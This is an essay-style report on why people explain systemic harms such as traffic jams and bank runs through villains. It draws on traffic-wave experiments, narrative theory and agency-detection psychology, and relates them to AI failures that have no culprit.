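# Why stories turn systemic harms into the work of villains, and what this means for AI failures that have no culprit

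## What is a systemic harm, and what does it mean to give it a villain?

A systemic harm arises from the way many parts, rules or incentives interact, and would persist if any one person involved were replaced. Common examples are traffic jams, bank runs and overfished seas. People often explain such harms through a villain, a character whom a story shows causing harm on purpose or with knowing indifference. Psychologists, narrative scholars and accident investigators have each studied parts of this habit. It is also relevant to how the public understands failures of artificial intelligence (AI), since nobody intended some of these failures.

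Physicists have produced a small systemic harm under controlled conditions. In March 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and his colleagues published an experiment in which 22 cars drove round a circular track 230 metres in circumference. The researchers asked the drivers to keep to a steady 30 km/h, according to *An accident?* (2008), a press release from the Institute of Physics. The track had no junctions or roadworks, and the cars began evenly spaced and at the same speed, but a jam of stationary and crawling cars still formed. It took five minutes to form according to *Jam formation and collective motions of self-driven particles* (Sugiyama, 2014), and roughly ten according to *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009). The jam then travelled backwards round the ring at about 20 km/h, which is about as fast as jams travel back along Japanese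 expressways.

With 22 cars on 230 metres of road, each car has about 10.5 metres to itself. If the cars are 3.9 metres long, as they were in the group's later repeat, the gap to the next bumper is about 6.5 metres, which a car at 30 km/h covers in 0.8 seconds. No driver holds a speed perfectly, so sooner or later one car slows a little and the gap behind it shrinks. The next driver notices a moment late and, with less room left, brakes slightly harder. Each driver further back brakes harder still, until a car somewhere on the ring has to stop. Cars then leave the front of the jam one at a time while others join the back, so the jam moves backwards even though the cars in it move forwards.

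Sugiyama and four co-authors had a mathematical account of this well before they had the cars. In their optimal velocity model of the mid-1990s, each driver has a preferred speed V, which rises with the gap ahead, and corrects towards it at a rate a:

acceleration = a × (V(gap) − current speed)

Even, steady flow is unstable whenever a < 2V′(b), where b is the average spacing between cars and V′(b) is how steeply the preferred speed changes with the gap at that spacing. So jams form when drivers correct their speed slowly compared with how much a small change in the gap alters the speed they want. The drivers in the model are identical, and none is reckless or incompetent, but a jam still forms once the spacing is tight enough.

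Some traffic engineers disagree, holding that every jam has a bottleneck behind it and that a jam seems to have no cause only because nobody has looked far enough. *Traffic experiment reveals the nature of car-following* (2014) contrasts this view with the physicists' view. Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) partly answered the engineers' objection in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*. The team, which included Sugiyama, removed the pitching mound and artificial turf from an indoor baseball stadium, covered the positions of the bases with grey sheets so that the floor would look uniform, and ran cars of a single model on a 314-metre ring. With 25 cars or fewer, traffic flowed freely. With 28 or more, jams appeared. Even if some flaw too small to see mattered only in dense traffic, as a defender of the bottleneck view could still argue, it would explain very little,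 because at that density any ripple in speed would have the same effect. Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves*, now treat it as well known that ordinary driving is enough to produce these waves, though they allow that a sudden lane change may set one off on a real motorway.

### The centralized mindset

Twelve years before the Japanese result, Mitchel Resnick of the MIT Media Laboratory had seen the same phenomenon in students' computer simulations. *Beyond the Centralized Mindset* (Resnick, 1996) describes about a dozen high-school students who worked with StarLogo, a programming environment in which thousands of simple objects follow their own rules at the same time. Two of them, whom he calls Ari and Fadhil, gave each simulated car three rules: slow down if there is a car close ahead, otherwise speed up to the limit, and slow down on detecting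 a police radar trap. A jam formed behind the trap, as they had expected. When they removed the trap, Fadhil predicted that the cars would settle into even spacing at constant speed because nothing was left to cause a jam, but a jam formed again.

Other students to whom Resnick showed the program made the same prediction, and none expected a jam. Most firmly believed that a jam needs a "seed", such as an accident or a broken bridge. Fadhil next suggested that the jams formed because the cars had started at different speeds. The pair gave all the cars the same starting speed, but jams still formed.

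When a pattern looks organised, people tend to look for a leader. Slime mould cells live separately while food is plentiful and gather into a cluster of tens of thousands when it runs short. In *Thinking in Levels*, Wilensky and Resnick (1999) asked students how they would program this, and most immediately put one cell in charge of giving orders to the rest. Biologists, too, believed for years that special "pacemaker" cells summoned the others, and many went on assuming it for a decade after Keller and Segel published a model in 1970 that worked without any. Wilensky and Resnick call this tendency to assume central control, even where there is none, the centralized mindset.

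They also asked about two dozen people, including MIT researchers, whether a better sense of smell would make the simulated cells form more clusters or fewer, and whether the clusters would be larger or smaller. The correct answer was more clusters and smaller ones, but more than three-quarters got it wrong. Many reasoned that the cells were trying to get together, so a better sense of smell would help them form larger clusters. But the cells in the program only turn towards the strongest scent, and with a better sense of smell each one finds others sooner and stays with a smaller group.

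The evidence for a "centralized mindset" is thinner than the popularity of the phrase suggests. Resnick and Wilensky (1998), in *Diving into Complexity*, write that "most people" have centralized mindsets, and they list traffic jams among the things that many people struggle to understand as a result. They relied on informal case studies. Resnick's students were teenage volunteers willing to travel to MIT, he worked alongside them and challenged their assumptions, and there was no comparison group. Later research has been mixed. Grotzer, Solis and Derbiszewska (2014), in *Leveraging Fourth and Sixth Graders' Experiences to Reveal Understanding of the Forms*, interviewed eight schoolchildren about leaderless processes in familiar settings, before and after some teaching, and found that the children understood distributed causes better than the researchers had expected. The children had most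 trouble with the way the actors' behaviours feed on one another, which is what produces the jam on the ring. With a dozen teenagers in one study and eight children in the other, neither overturns the other. Both are consistent with a modest reading, that people often fail to foresee what interaction alone can do, and fail more often in systems they do not know from the inside.

The centralized mindset is also limited as an explanation because looking for a seed is not the same as looking for a villain. The students who wanted an accident or a broken bridge were asking for a starting point, and neither needs a culprit. Even the cell in charge was a manager that meant no harm. The step from "something must have started this" to "someone must have meant this" needs separate evidence.

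### Three ways to put a villain in

An agentless failure is a failure that no person or machine aimed at, so it has no villain, though people may have been careless in allowing it. AI systems can fail in this way through drift, in which a system gradually becomes less suited to the world or purpose it serves. They can also fail through correlated error, in which several systems make the same mistake at the same time because they share data, design or a supplier.

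Agentless failures and systemic harms overlap, but they are different. A mechanic who forgets to tighten a bolt causes an agentless failure, but the harm is not systemic because a more careful mechanic would have prevented it. A manager who knowingly sells a harmful product because competitors will otherwise take the market causes a systemic harm, since a successor under the same pressure would probably do the same. Yet the manager still meets the definition of a villain because of this knowing indifference.

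Personification is describing something that has no mind as if it had aims. Someone who thinks that slime-mould cells are trying to get together is personifying them, and so is anyone who complains that the traffic is out to get them. Much of this is harmless shorthand, but it misleads when someone uses the supposed aim to predict what the thing will do.

When somebody gives a systemic harm a villain, they may be doing any of three things, and it is easy to mistake one for another:

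- Inventing an agent where none exists. A saboteur on the ring would be an invention, as the commander among the slime-mould cells was.
- Inflating the role of a real but minor agent. Some driver on the ring did brake first, and a storyteller could make that driver the author of the jam.
- Naming a real agent who is largely responsible. If a driver parks across the only lane and a queue forms, it is simply accurate to say who caused the queue.

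An invented villain is the easiest kind to refute, because the agent does not exist. A story that inflates a real agent's role is harder to refute, because every statement in it may be true (the driver braked, and a jam followed) even though it attributes too much of the harm to that agent. A critic who has learned to distrust villains can make the opposite mistake and blame "the system" for something that a particular person did and could have chosen not to do.

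### The replacement test

We can sort most of these cases by asking whether the harm would persist if an ordinary substitute with the same information and incentives took this person's place.

The ring is the easy case, because the jam comes even if another ordinary driver replaces the one who braked first. Tadaki and colleagues had 52 college students take turns driving, and on the second day, which the team used for its main analysis, jams depended on the number of cars on the track. This evidence is indirect, because the team did not set out to compare individual drivers, but a repeat on another continent supports it. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) had University of Arizona employees drive 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre ring, and a wave appeared in each of the three experiments.

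The same experiments show why the substitute has to be ordinary. After a wave had formed, Stern and colleagues switched one car to automatic speed control, which held a steady speed close to the traffic's average. At the best setting, hard braking fell from 8.58 to 0.12 events per car per kilometre, and about 14 per cent more cars got round in an hour. A trained human driver who held a steady speed cut hard braking by 76 per cent. In both runs the wave came back when the car returned to ordinary driving. These are single runs, and the researchers had told the other drivers to close any gaps so that none of them would smooth out the wave on purpose. Still, one exceptionally steady driver can evidently prevent a jam that an ordinary one cannot. This is presumably true at any place on the ring, so no driver can be singled out for failing to prevent the jam. Changing how everyone drives also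 matters. On the first day in the baseball stadium, the students drove with extreme caution, and their speeds did not become more erratic as the track filled up.

Ari and Fadhil's radar trap is a mixed case if we imagine a police officer who set it. A jam stood behind the trap even when only a quarter of the cars carried detectors, because the cars that slowed down held up the rest. A motorist in that jam who blamed the officer would be partly right. But jams form without the trap too, in other places, and drift backwards along the road. The officer decided where one jam stood and may have made the delay worse, though we don't know by how much, because Resnick reports no measurements of delay with and without the trap.

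With 28 to 30 cars on the stadium ring, Tadaki and colleagues found both free and jammed flow at the same density, as happens on expressways in moderately heavy traffic. Sugiyama's model also has a range in which both kinds of flow are stable. One driver who brakes hard in that range could well decide whether a jam forms, but only because there are already enough cars to make a jam possible.

Sugiyama's group also chose the number of cars, picking a density at which they expected smooth flow to break down. On a toll road, whoever sets the rules for entry makes that choice, and *An accident?* raises the possibility of admitting only as many cars as the road can carry. Replacing a driver would change nothing there, but replacing the person who sets the limit might change a great deal, unless the successor came under the same pressure to let everyone on. We should therefore also ask whether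 replacing people far from the scene would change the outcome. The answer concerns causes and doesn't settle who is guilty, since the manager with the harmful product could be replaced without changing the outcome and may still be guilty.

In most real cases, rules and incentives make a harm likely, and particular people make it larger or bring it on sooner, so a story with a villain can be partly true.

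Why people look for a villain is a separate question from whether the villain is real. This report first covers what a story needs to be a story, then the psychology of detecting agents and judging intent, how people explain accidents, and which stories spread. It covers what to expect of public attention to AI failures that have no culprit last, because that depends on all the earlier topics.

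## Does a story need someone who wants something?

In *Morphology of the Folktale* (1928), the Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp compared Russian tales to find what all fairy tales have in common. He noticed that the characters varied far more than their actions. In one tale, a tsar gives the hero an eagle, which carries him to another kingdom. In others, the hero gets a horse from an old man, a little boat from a sorcerer or a ring from a princess, and again ends up in another kingdom. Propp called a recurring act of this kind a function and defined it by its place in the plot. Giving the hero money that he then spends on a wise cat is therefore a different function from rewarding him with money for bravery at the end.

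Propp counted 31 functions. Many tales lack some of them, but he held that the ones present always come in the same order. In "The Swan-Geese", the shortest tale he analysed, parents tell their daughter to look after her little brother and stay in the yard. She runs off to play, and geese carry the boy away. She goes after them but is rude to a stove, an apple tree and a river that could have told her the way, so she has to learn it from a hedgehog. She finds her brother in the hut of the witch Baba Yaga, grabs him and gets home with the geese chasing them.

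The theft of the boy is Propp's eighth function, villainy. Propp called this function "exceptionally important" because it sets the tale moving, while the seven before it only prepare for it. He listed 19 forms of villainy, including kidnapping, murder and declaring war, but also a mare eating a haystack and a crane stealing peas.

Propp divided the functions among seven roles: the villain, the donor (who tests the hero and provides a magical object), the helper, the princess together with her father, the dispatcher, the hero and the false hero. Only a character's deeds determine their role. A witch who kidnaps a boy and then loses a magic kerchief to him is both villain and donor, though she never meant to give him anything. Propp thought that characters' feelings and intentions don't affect the course of the plot, and he noted that the tales don't explain why a dragon kidnaps a princess.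 So a villain in his sense need only do harm, even without intending it or knowingly disregarding it.

Many of the tales Propp studied begin without villainy. The hero has no bride, or wants a magic sabre, or the household has run out of money, and he leaves home to put this right. Propp called this kind of opening a lack and treated it as the equivalent of villainy, since the hero goes on the same quest whether a dragon has carried off his bride or he never had one. Every tale he studied needed one or the other. His scheme therefore requires somebody with a need or a wish, but not a villain, because in his definition of a lack, a family member "either lacks something or desires to have something".

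Some tales that begin with a lack still have a villain. A tsar who wants the hero's wife may send the hero after some wonder that nobody needs, just to get rid of him. Propp classed this as a lack, although the sender is usually punished as a villain in the end. Propp also suspected that all fairy tales are variants of one basic tale in which a dragon kidnaps a princess, but he said that proving it would take a separate study.

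### A bank run as a story

Algirdas Julien Greimas, a Lithuanian linguist working in France, reduced Propp's roles to six and meant them to fit any narrative. According to Herman's *Existentialist Roots of Narrative Actants* (2000), Greimas published the scheme in 1966 and refined it in 1973. He called the roles actants to distinguish them from the particular characters who fill them. A subject seeks an object. A sender starts the quest, and a receiver benefits from it. A helper assists the subject, and an opponent hinders it.

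An actant need not be a person. In one of Greimas's own examples, the classical philosopher's search for knowledge, the opponent is matter.

Neither scheme was designed for systemic harms, but we can apply both to one, such as a run on a sound bank. The bank has lent out most of what its customers deposited, so it cannot repay all of them at once. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw has a reason to withdraw first. Once enough people expect this, they all queue up and the bank runs out of cash, although none of them wanted it to fail.

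In Propp's scheme, the story could open with a lack, since money is among the missing things he lists. The bank's manager learns of the shortage and sets out to find cash. The central bank is the donor. It tests him by demanding security for a loan, then provides the money, which ends the lack. A storyteller who wanted a villain could instead open with a rival spreading a false rumour, and the manager's quest would be the same.

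Greimas's roles are just as easy to fill:

| Role | Greimas's philosopher | The bank run |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The philosopher | The manager |
| Object | The world | Enough cash to stay open |
| Sender | God | The bank's board |
| Receiver | Mankind | The depositors |
| Helper | Mind | The central bank |
| Opponent | Matter | Panic |

So a storyteller can fit a bank run into either scheme without accusing anyone. But in both, the story becomes one about the manager's search for cash, and the reason the cash ran out becomes background. Propp said that a lack is a situation, which may have lasted for years before the tale begins, so the tale can leave out how a thousand reasonable decisions emptied the vault. Greimas's scheme has a further difficulty, because the panic consists of the depositors, who are also the people the manager is trying to save. To keep the two roles apart, the storyteller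 has to treat panic as something separate from the depositors, which makes it easy to start writing about it as if it had aims.

### What readers remember when nobody has a goal

Propp and Greimas looked for structure in texts. In the 1970s psychologists asked whether readers and listeners have a similar structure in mind, and described it with "story grammars", rules for which parts of a story can follow which. In the grammar of Nancy Stein and Christine Glenn (1979), a story has a setting and at least one episode. In an episode, something happens to a character, who reacts, forms a goal, tries to achieve it, gets a result and responds to that result. Jean Mandler and Nancy Johnson (1977) proposed much the same sequence, but also allowed a simpler episode in which a character reacts and acts without forming a goal.

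In a 1977 experiment, Perry Thorndyke tested what a goal contributes to a story. One of his stories was about farmers on an island short of water who want to build a canal. The islanders vote for it, but the senate approves only a much smaller one, no water flows into it, and civil war looms. People who read a version that never mentioned what the farmers wanted found it harder to follow and remembered less of it than people who read the original.

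This story has no villain. The senators thought the larger canal would damage the environment, and the goal belonged to a group of people. Readers could evidently manage without a culprit, but they did worse when the goal was removed.

Even so, the experiment doesn't show that a story needs a goal. Removing the canal as an aim also removed causal links, because a reader can no longer tell why the farmers form an association or why anyone votes. Tom Trabasso and Paul van den Broek (1985) later found that people's memory for a story event depended heavily on how many causal connections it had to other events, and much less on its category in a story grammar. Goals may help mainly because they are a convenient way to connect events. If so, an account that linked its events clearly in some other way might be just as memorable.

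### Can anyone narrate natural selection?

The farmers wanted something, but natural selection doesn't depend on anyone wanting anything. Some members of a population have inherited traits that help them leave more offspring, so those traits become more common. H. Porter Abbott, an American literary scholar, argued in 2003 that this process gives a storyteller no agent and no purposeful action to work with. Walsh (2011) endorses the argument in *The Force of Fictions*.

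Abbott developed this idea in 2008 with an example that Raipola describes in *Unnarratable Matter*. *Ambulocetus*, an ancestor of whales and dolphins that lived about 50 million years ago, could both walk and swim. We can tell a story about one male *Ambulocetus*, who grows up, goes hungry, escapes predators, mates and dies. We can also tell a story about the whole lineage, in which *Ambulocetus* evolves into *Kutchicetus*, which evolves into *Protocetus*, and so on down to modern dolphins. In the second story, the words "evolves into" take the place of a cause. The actual cause lies between the two stories, in millions of lives that went slightly better or worse, partly by chance, and none of them mattered much on its own. Abbott concluded that nobody can narrate this middle part.

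He made the same claim about emergent behaviour in general, meaning patterns that arise from many local interactions without any plan or leader, such as traffic and the stock market. He thought that because people want a story anyway, they fall back on what he called the narrative of centralized control, which assumes that something separate from the group must be directing it. For example, people once supposed that a flock of birds follows one leading bird. McAllister's *The Rhetoric of Emergence in Narrative* identifies the supposed controller of evolution as an intelligent designer.

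This is close to the centralized mindset that Resnick and Wilensky described, but Abbott attributes the error to the form that stories take. Evelyn Fox Keller, whose model of slime mould had no leading cell, drew a similar lesson from her colleagues' attachment to the idea of one. *Emergent Emergencies in Complex Ecosystems* quotes her warning that scientists risk imposing on nature "the very stories we like to hear". Abbott also suggested that people tell such stories because they fear losing their mental grip on events, especially in times of stress, but that is a psychological claim that can't be tested by reading stories.

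Some of the better evidence for Abbott's view comes from writers who know the science and try hard to avoid the mistake. Walsh notes that Charles Darwin and Richard Dawkins both sometimes wrote as if nature or the gene were an agent, but only figuratively, to explain their ideas. Freestone (2024), in *Evolution Isn't Teleological, Writing About it Is*, collects more cases from popular science books. Alex Rosenberg, a philosopher who denies that nature has any purpose, admitted that he had not entirely kept phrases such as "in order to" out of his description of an ant colony. Freestone thinks the problem comes from language itself as well as from narrative, because a subject followed by an active verb already suggests someone acting on purpose.

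It is less clear how much harm the language of purpose does. David Hanke, a plant scientist, accused Dawkins of thinking unscientifically for writing that certain cells "need" to preserve the genome and that there may be a "reason" for it. Freestone points out that nearly all writing in biology, including technical papers, would fail that standard. Freestone's examples show that writers can hardly avoid such language, but not that readers come to believe genes have plans. A reader of Dawkins would have to overlook much explicit argument to believe that.

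Walsh makes a stronger claim than Abbott does. He thinks that when people explain events in time, they always include an agent at some level, however faint, and that an account without one doesn't feel to them like an explanation. But he also says that any description of what the mind does at this level must be largely conjecture, and he offers his own as a model that fits what people visibly do. The claim is also hard to test, because no example could contradict it if every cause counts as a faint sort of agent.

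### The case that emergence can be narrated

David Herman disagreed with Abbott in a 2018 book, and McAllister summarises his argument. Herman accepted that stories work best for events on a human scale, but denied that they are limited to those events. Writers can use allegory, for example, or imagine how things might have gone otherwise. They can also treat "species" as a useful device with several overlapping definitions, rather than as one real category with sharp boundaries. A story built this way can move between one animal's life and the history of its species.

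McAllister grants that emergence may be impossible to narrate, but he replies that people narrate it anyway, so critics should study how they do it and for what purpose. Walt Disney's *Fantasia* (1940), for example, covers the early history of life in one musical sequence. Creatures float in a primordial soup, then fish appear, and the viewer infers the connection. McAllister would count this as a narrative, if a distorted one, because he uses the critic James Phelan's definition, in which somebody tells somebody else, for some purpose, that something happened. That definition does not require a character who wants something.

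He adds that a writer can explain an event by the conditions around it as well as by earlier events. To explain an emergent event, the writer would list several conditions that all held at the time. This would suit the bank run well. The vault emptied because the bank had lent out its deposits, each depositor could see the queue, and the people at the back had reason to think they would get nothing.

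In Michael Crichton's novel *Jurassic Park* (1990), the owners of a dinosaur park believe that they control it, but it breaks down through interactions they failed to foresee. *Emergent Emergencies in Complex Ecosystems* argues that such fiction can teach readers about complex systems, partly because a novel can include non-narrative material and comment on its own storytelling. The essay concedes that Crichton's tidy ending works against his message. The novel is also full of people who want things, and readers can easily blame an owner who overrates his control.

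Part of this dispute is about the word "narrate". In the jam on Sugiyama's ring, each driver brakes a little harder than the one ahead until somebody has to stop. This is a chain of events, each causing the next, and it has no villain. It even shows how the drivers' individual actions produce a pattern nobody wanted. So Abbott's claim looks too strong if it covers all emergent behaviour.

The ring is unusually easy to explain with a story, though, because the cars are in single file and each driver reacts mainly to the car in front, so the causes form a sequence. The causes in natural selection don't. Even on the ring, the story doesn't explain why a small slowdown dies away when there are fewer cars. That depends on the number of cars and the drivers' reaction rate, which are conditions, not events. A good explanation of a jam therefore includes both the story and the conditions.

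### Game of Thrones and The Wire

Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who writes about technology, made a related complaint about television in a 2019 Scientific American article, *The Real Reason Fans Hate the Last Season of Game of Thrones*. She distinguished psychological storytelling, in which what happens depends on the characters' personalities and inner lives, from sociological storytelling. In sociological storytelling the characters still have personalities and make choices, but institutions, incentives and events explain much of what they choose. She thinks you can recognize a sociological story by whether viewers can put themselves in any character's place, even that of someone who does terrible things, and imagine making the same choices.

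*Game of Thrones* is a fantasy series about rival families fighting over a kingdom, based on novels by George R. R. Martin. Ned Stark, who had seemed to be its hero, dies at the end of the first season. The heir who took his place dies in the third, and the plot continues. Tufekci took this as evidence that the story didn't depend on any single character. She argued that once the series had overtaken the novels, its writers, David Benioff and D. B. Weiss, went back to the psychological storytelling they knew.

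Tufekci's main example is Daenerys Targaryen, who begins by freeing slaves and ends by burning a city that has already surrendered. Tufekci thought that Martin had probably given the writers this ending and that it could have worked. Daenerys had relied on war and dragons for years, and the series could have shown how those tools changed her, as the pursuit of power had already changed her rival Cersei. Instead, the series explained the massacre by a sudden impulse and inherited madness. The massacre would be the same either way, but the explanation affects what a viewer might learn about preventing one.

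Tufekci's other example is *The Wire*, David Simon's drama about Baltimore. It follows police officers, drug dealers, dock workers, teachers, city officials and journalists, and she describes the star of each season as an institution rather than a person. The second season is about the decline of unionised work, and the fourth is about schools. She says viewers could understand everyone in it, and that no character was simply good or bad.

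She then applied the argument to her own field, writing that books and articles about digital technology dwell on the personalities of people such as Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos, and that the inability to tell sociological stories is one of the main reasons society is struggling to respond to machine intelligence. Tufekci's argument is a version of the replacement test, since she says we shouldn't expect replacing one of these executives to change the results dramatically unless the incentives and structures around the company change too.

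The point about executives is plausible, though "dramatically" leaves room for one person to make a good deal of difference. The claim about public understanding rests only on Tufekci's experience as a writer on technology and an analogy to television. Testing it would require giving people the same facts about an AI system, once as a story about its makers and once as a story about the pressures on them, and comparing what they understood and which remedies they favoured. Without that comparison, the causation could easily run the other way. People who don't understand how a technology company makes its decisions may focus on its chief executive because he is the part they can follow.

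Her account of why *Game of Thrones* declined has a similar weakness. The later seasons changed their storytelling method after they ran out of novels to adapt, but the last season was also short and, she says, full of plot holes and convenient coincidences. She regards these as surface problems. But they appeared at about the same time as the change of method, so we cannot tell from the fans' disappointment which mattered most.

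*Game of Thrones* and *The Wire* show that a long and popular story can include villains without making their wickedness the explanation for everything that goes wrong. This only partly supports the claim that villains are a convention of the television industry and that narrative can do without them, because both series have villains. *Game of Thrones* has plenty, even in its admired seasons, and Tufekci herself calls one character a villain and says that Cersei becomes an evil actor. *The Wire* has people who order murders, and by the definition used here, anyone who knowingly does such harm is a villain, however well we understand the circumstances. Thorndyke's canal and Propp's tales of lack are better evidence that a story can have no villain at all, although they are much smaller stories.

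The television industry also can't have invented the habit of blaming villains, because storytellers were blaming dragons and stepmothers for centuries before studios existed. The industry may have strengthened the preference or only profited from it, and we can't tell which from two successful exceptions.

Stories in which no one wants anything are much harder to find. The second season of *The Wire* is about the decline of the Baltimore docks, which no one person caused. Viewers follow the decline largely through Frank Sobotka, a union official who wants the shipping channel dredged so that his members will have work again. He takes money from smugglers to pay for the lobbying.

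## Do people see agents where there are none?

The most famous evidence that people see minds in mindless things comes from a silent film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, psychologists at Smith College. For about two and a half minutes, a large triangle, a small triangle and a circle move around one another and in and out of a diagram of a house. Heider and Simmel (1944) asked students to interpret the film.

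In the first experiment, 34 students were told only to "write down what happened", according to Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism*. Only one used almost entirely geometric terms. The others described living beings, usually people.

Heider and Simmel gave a second group a list of questions that began with "What kind of a person is the big triangle?" and went on to ask why the two triangles fought. According to UC San Diego's *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*, 97 per cent described the big triangle as aggressive or a bully, and "villain" was among the words they used. 47 per cent described the small triangle as brave, and 75 per cent described the circle as timid or frightened. These percentages are weaker evidence than the first result, because the questions already treated the shapes as persons who had fought.

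Most people still saw human actions when the film was run backwards. A later account claimed that this destroys the illusion, but Orphan Film Symposium (2008) points out that only two viewers of the reversed version did not see human actions.

Viewers agree less about who is in the wrong. A writer in The Psychologist has shown the film informally to thousands of people. Some thought the big triangle was abusing his family, and others thought his partner had betrayed him with the small triangle. One saw a witch trying to catch two children, and some saw a harmless oaf pestered by tiny invaders. The writer gives no counts, but people can evidently all see agents in the film without agreeing on a villain.

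Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, object to using the film as evidence that people see too many agents. Heider and Simmel deliberately made the shapes move like agents, and only living things and things designed to imitate them move that way. When later researchers changed or removed these cues, viewers stopped seeing agents. The students also knew that triangles aren't alive, and were probably describing the scene they thought the filmmakers wanted to show. In that sense they detected a real mind, the filmmakers'. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* tested the findings 75 years later with 32 new videos, but their makers also designed these to show social plots. So the film shows how few cues people need to recognise an agent, but not that they mistakenly see agents when nobody has planted the cues.

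### The hyperactive agency detection device

The claim that people see agents where there are none comes mainly from the study of religion. In 1980 the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie proposed that religious belief is a by-product of a tendency to mistake ambiguous things for humanlike agents. In 2000 the psychologist Justin Barrett named a related idea the hypersensitive (or hyperactive) agency detection device, or HADD. He meant a specialised mental mechanism that responds to slight evidence of an agent and so produces many false alarms.

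Both men explained the tendency by evolution. A walker in the woods who mistakes a stick for a snake loses little, but one who mistakes a snake for a stick may die. We can write this as a decision rule. Let p be the probability that an agent made a noise, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a real agent. Ignoring the noise costs p × M on average, and reacting to it costs (1 − p) × F. Reacting is therefore the better choice when

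p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

If M is 100 and F is 1, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. At that threshold, 100 of every 101 noises that make the walker run are harmless, but running is still no worse than staying.

The threshold depends heavily on how much harm each kind of error does. If each false alarm ruined a hunt and did 10 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold would rise to about 9 per cent. Marc Andersen's *Predictive coding in agency detection* (2019) raises the related problem of how people with a device this prone to error could still be calibrated well enough to hunt large game in groups.

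The rule is also about what to do, and following it doesn't require a false belief. The walker can back away from a rustle while thinking it is almost certainly the wind. Believing in spirits or saboteurs takes a further step that isn't part of the calculation. Willard and Russell-Wilks add that someone running away doesn't need to work out what the agent thinks or wants.

### Looking for the bias in experiments

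If perception works on the principle of "better safe than sorry", people should report more agents as an image becomes harder to make out. Michiel van Elk and his colleagues tested this with noisy pictures of faces and houses, and with moving dots that might or might not trace a human figure. Andersen reports that they found no general tendency to see more agents as the noise increased.

These tasks are a better test of a fixed bias than of the evolutionary argument. Someone who misses a face on a laboratory screen loses nothing, so F and M are about equal, the threshold is one half, and the rule predicts no bias. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a bias that works the same way whatever the stakes, which is roughly what Guthrie proposed, than against one that appears only in danger.

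Experiments that add danger have given conflicting results. Maij and colleagues found no effect of threat in five studies published in 2019, while Nieuwboer and colleagues (2015) and van Elk (2021) reported that threat did increase false detections. But in all of these the threat was separate from the agents that participants were looking for. Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, connected the two. Their volunteers spent five minutes in a foggy virtual forest that contained no agents, and pressed a button whenever they felt they had detected one of the beings said to live there. One group heard a recording that described the beings as hostile, and the other heard one that described them as neutral.

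Of the 199 participants in the final sample, 65 per cent pressed the button at least once. The group expecting hostile beings pressed it 4.89 times on average and the other group 3.08 times, but individuals varied so much that this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .060). Participants mostly reacted to sounds, and some mistook their own virtual footsteps for another creature's. Only three reported seeing a being.

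This result doesn't show that threat has no effect, because a further test could not rule out a difference large enough to matter. Szymanek and colleagues also had to exclude many participants, which made a real effect harder to find. More anxious participants pressed the button more often, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.24). Thinking something was there could also have caused the anxiety.

### Expectation in place of a device

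Andersen thinks that people can make all these mistakes without a special device. His alternative is predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its predictions when they fail. How plausible a cause seems depends on how well it would explain the input and on how likely it was beforehand:

P(cause given input) ∝ P(input given cause) × P(cause)

In darkness or fog, several causes may explain what people sense about equally well, so people choose between them based on what they already expect. If your shoe bumps into something at night, you will probably think it is a snake if you are in a snake pit and a stone if you are in a quarry. In the face-and-house task, half the pictures are faces, so people who can't tell what they are looking at should answer "face" about half the time. Andersen would therefore expect the lack of bias toward either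 answer.

Experiments have supported his account fairly well. Szymanek and colleagues describe an earlier virtual-reality study by Andersen's group, in which people detected more non-existent agents when they expected more of them and when visibility was worse. In another study, people listened for voices in noise. Willard and Russell-Wilks report that those who expected many voices heard some that weren't there, while those who expected few missed some that were. The misses are the more useful finding, because we would have no reason to expect them from a device built to avoid misses.

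Expectation may also explain the reported effects of a helmet that the neuroscientist Michael Persinger used in his experiments. He claimed that its weak magnetic fields made 80 per cent of people feel that someone was present. Swedish researchers borrowed the equipment for a double-blind test and found that people had unusual experiences just as often with the helmet switched off. More suggestible people were more likely to have these experiences. Persinger disputed that the test was a true replication.

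Neil Van Leeuwen and Michiel van Elk have extended this reasoning to religion. In their model, people first learn from their culture that gods or spirits exist and then seek out personal experiences that support the belief. Sensing a presence would then be mostly a result of belief, rather than its source as the HADD theory proposes.

### What defenders of the device say

Boudry, a philosopher, agrees that most religious people got their beliefs from others, but points out that the first believer can't have. If false alarms occasionally turn into beliefs, and those beliefs occasionally spread, that could be enough to start a religion. He also notes that people who believe in the paranormal see more intention in randomly moving shapes. He finds it unlikely that believing in ghosts would affect how someone sees shapes on a screen, so he thinks the tendency to detect agents probably comes first.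 Willard and Russell-Wilks cite later studies that suggest the belief comes first.

Guthrie replied to Andersen that the experiments were never meant to test whether people see agents by default. Most of them compared believers with sceptics, or tested whether thinking about supernatural beings affects perception. He also denied that people are oversensitive to agents, since he thinks their sensitivity is about right given the stakes. Andersen answered that Guthrie had shown only that people mistake things for agents, not that they make this mistake more often than other mistakes. People sometimes take a boulder for a bear, but they also take paper for plastic and cats for cushions.

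Other commentators looked for a compromise. Maij and van Elk suggested that evolution may have left people with a high starting expectation of certain agents, such as snakes, and that people may react to these without consciously reporting them. *Explaining agency detection within a domain-specific, culturally attuned model* (Sasaki and Cohen, 2017) argued that any noise has endless possible causes, so some specialised mechanism must put "agent" among the first few a person considers. Andersen accepted that an innate expectation of agents is possible in theory, but said its defenders still have to show that it exists.

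Willard and Russell-Wilks conclude that HADD has gained "no supportive empirical evidence in almost 30 years". This is slightly too strong, given the two reports that threat increases false detections. But they are right that writers routinely cite the device as an explanation although nobody has established that it exists.

### Do people assume that every act is deliberate?

In *It's No Accident* (2008), Evelyn Rosset made a different claim, about cases where people already know who acted. She proposed that adults judge all human actions to be intentional by default and have to override this judgment to see an action as an accident.

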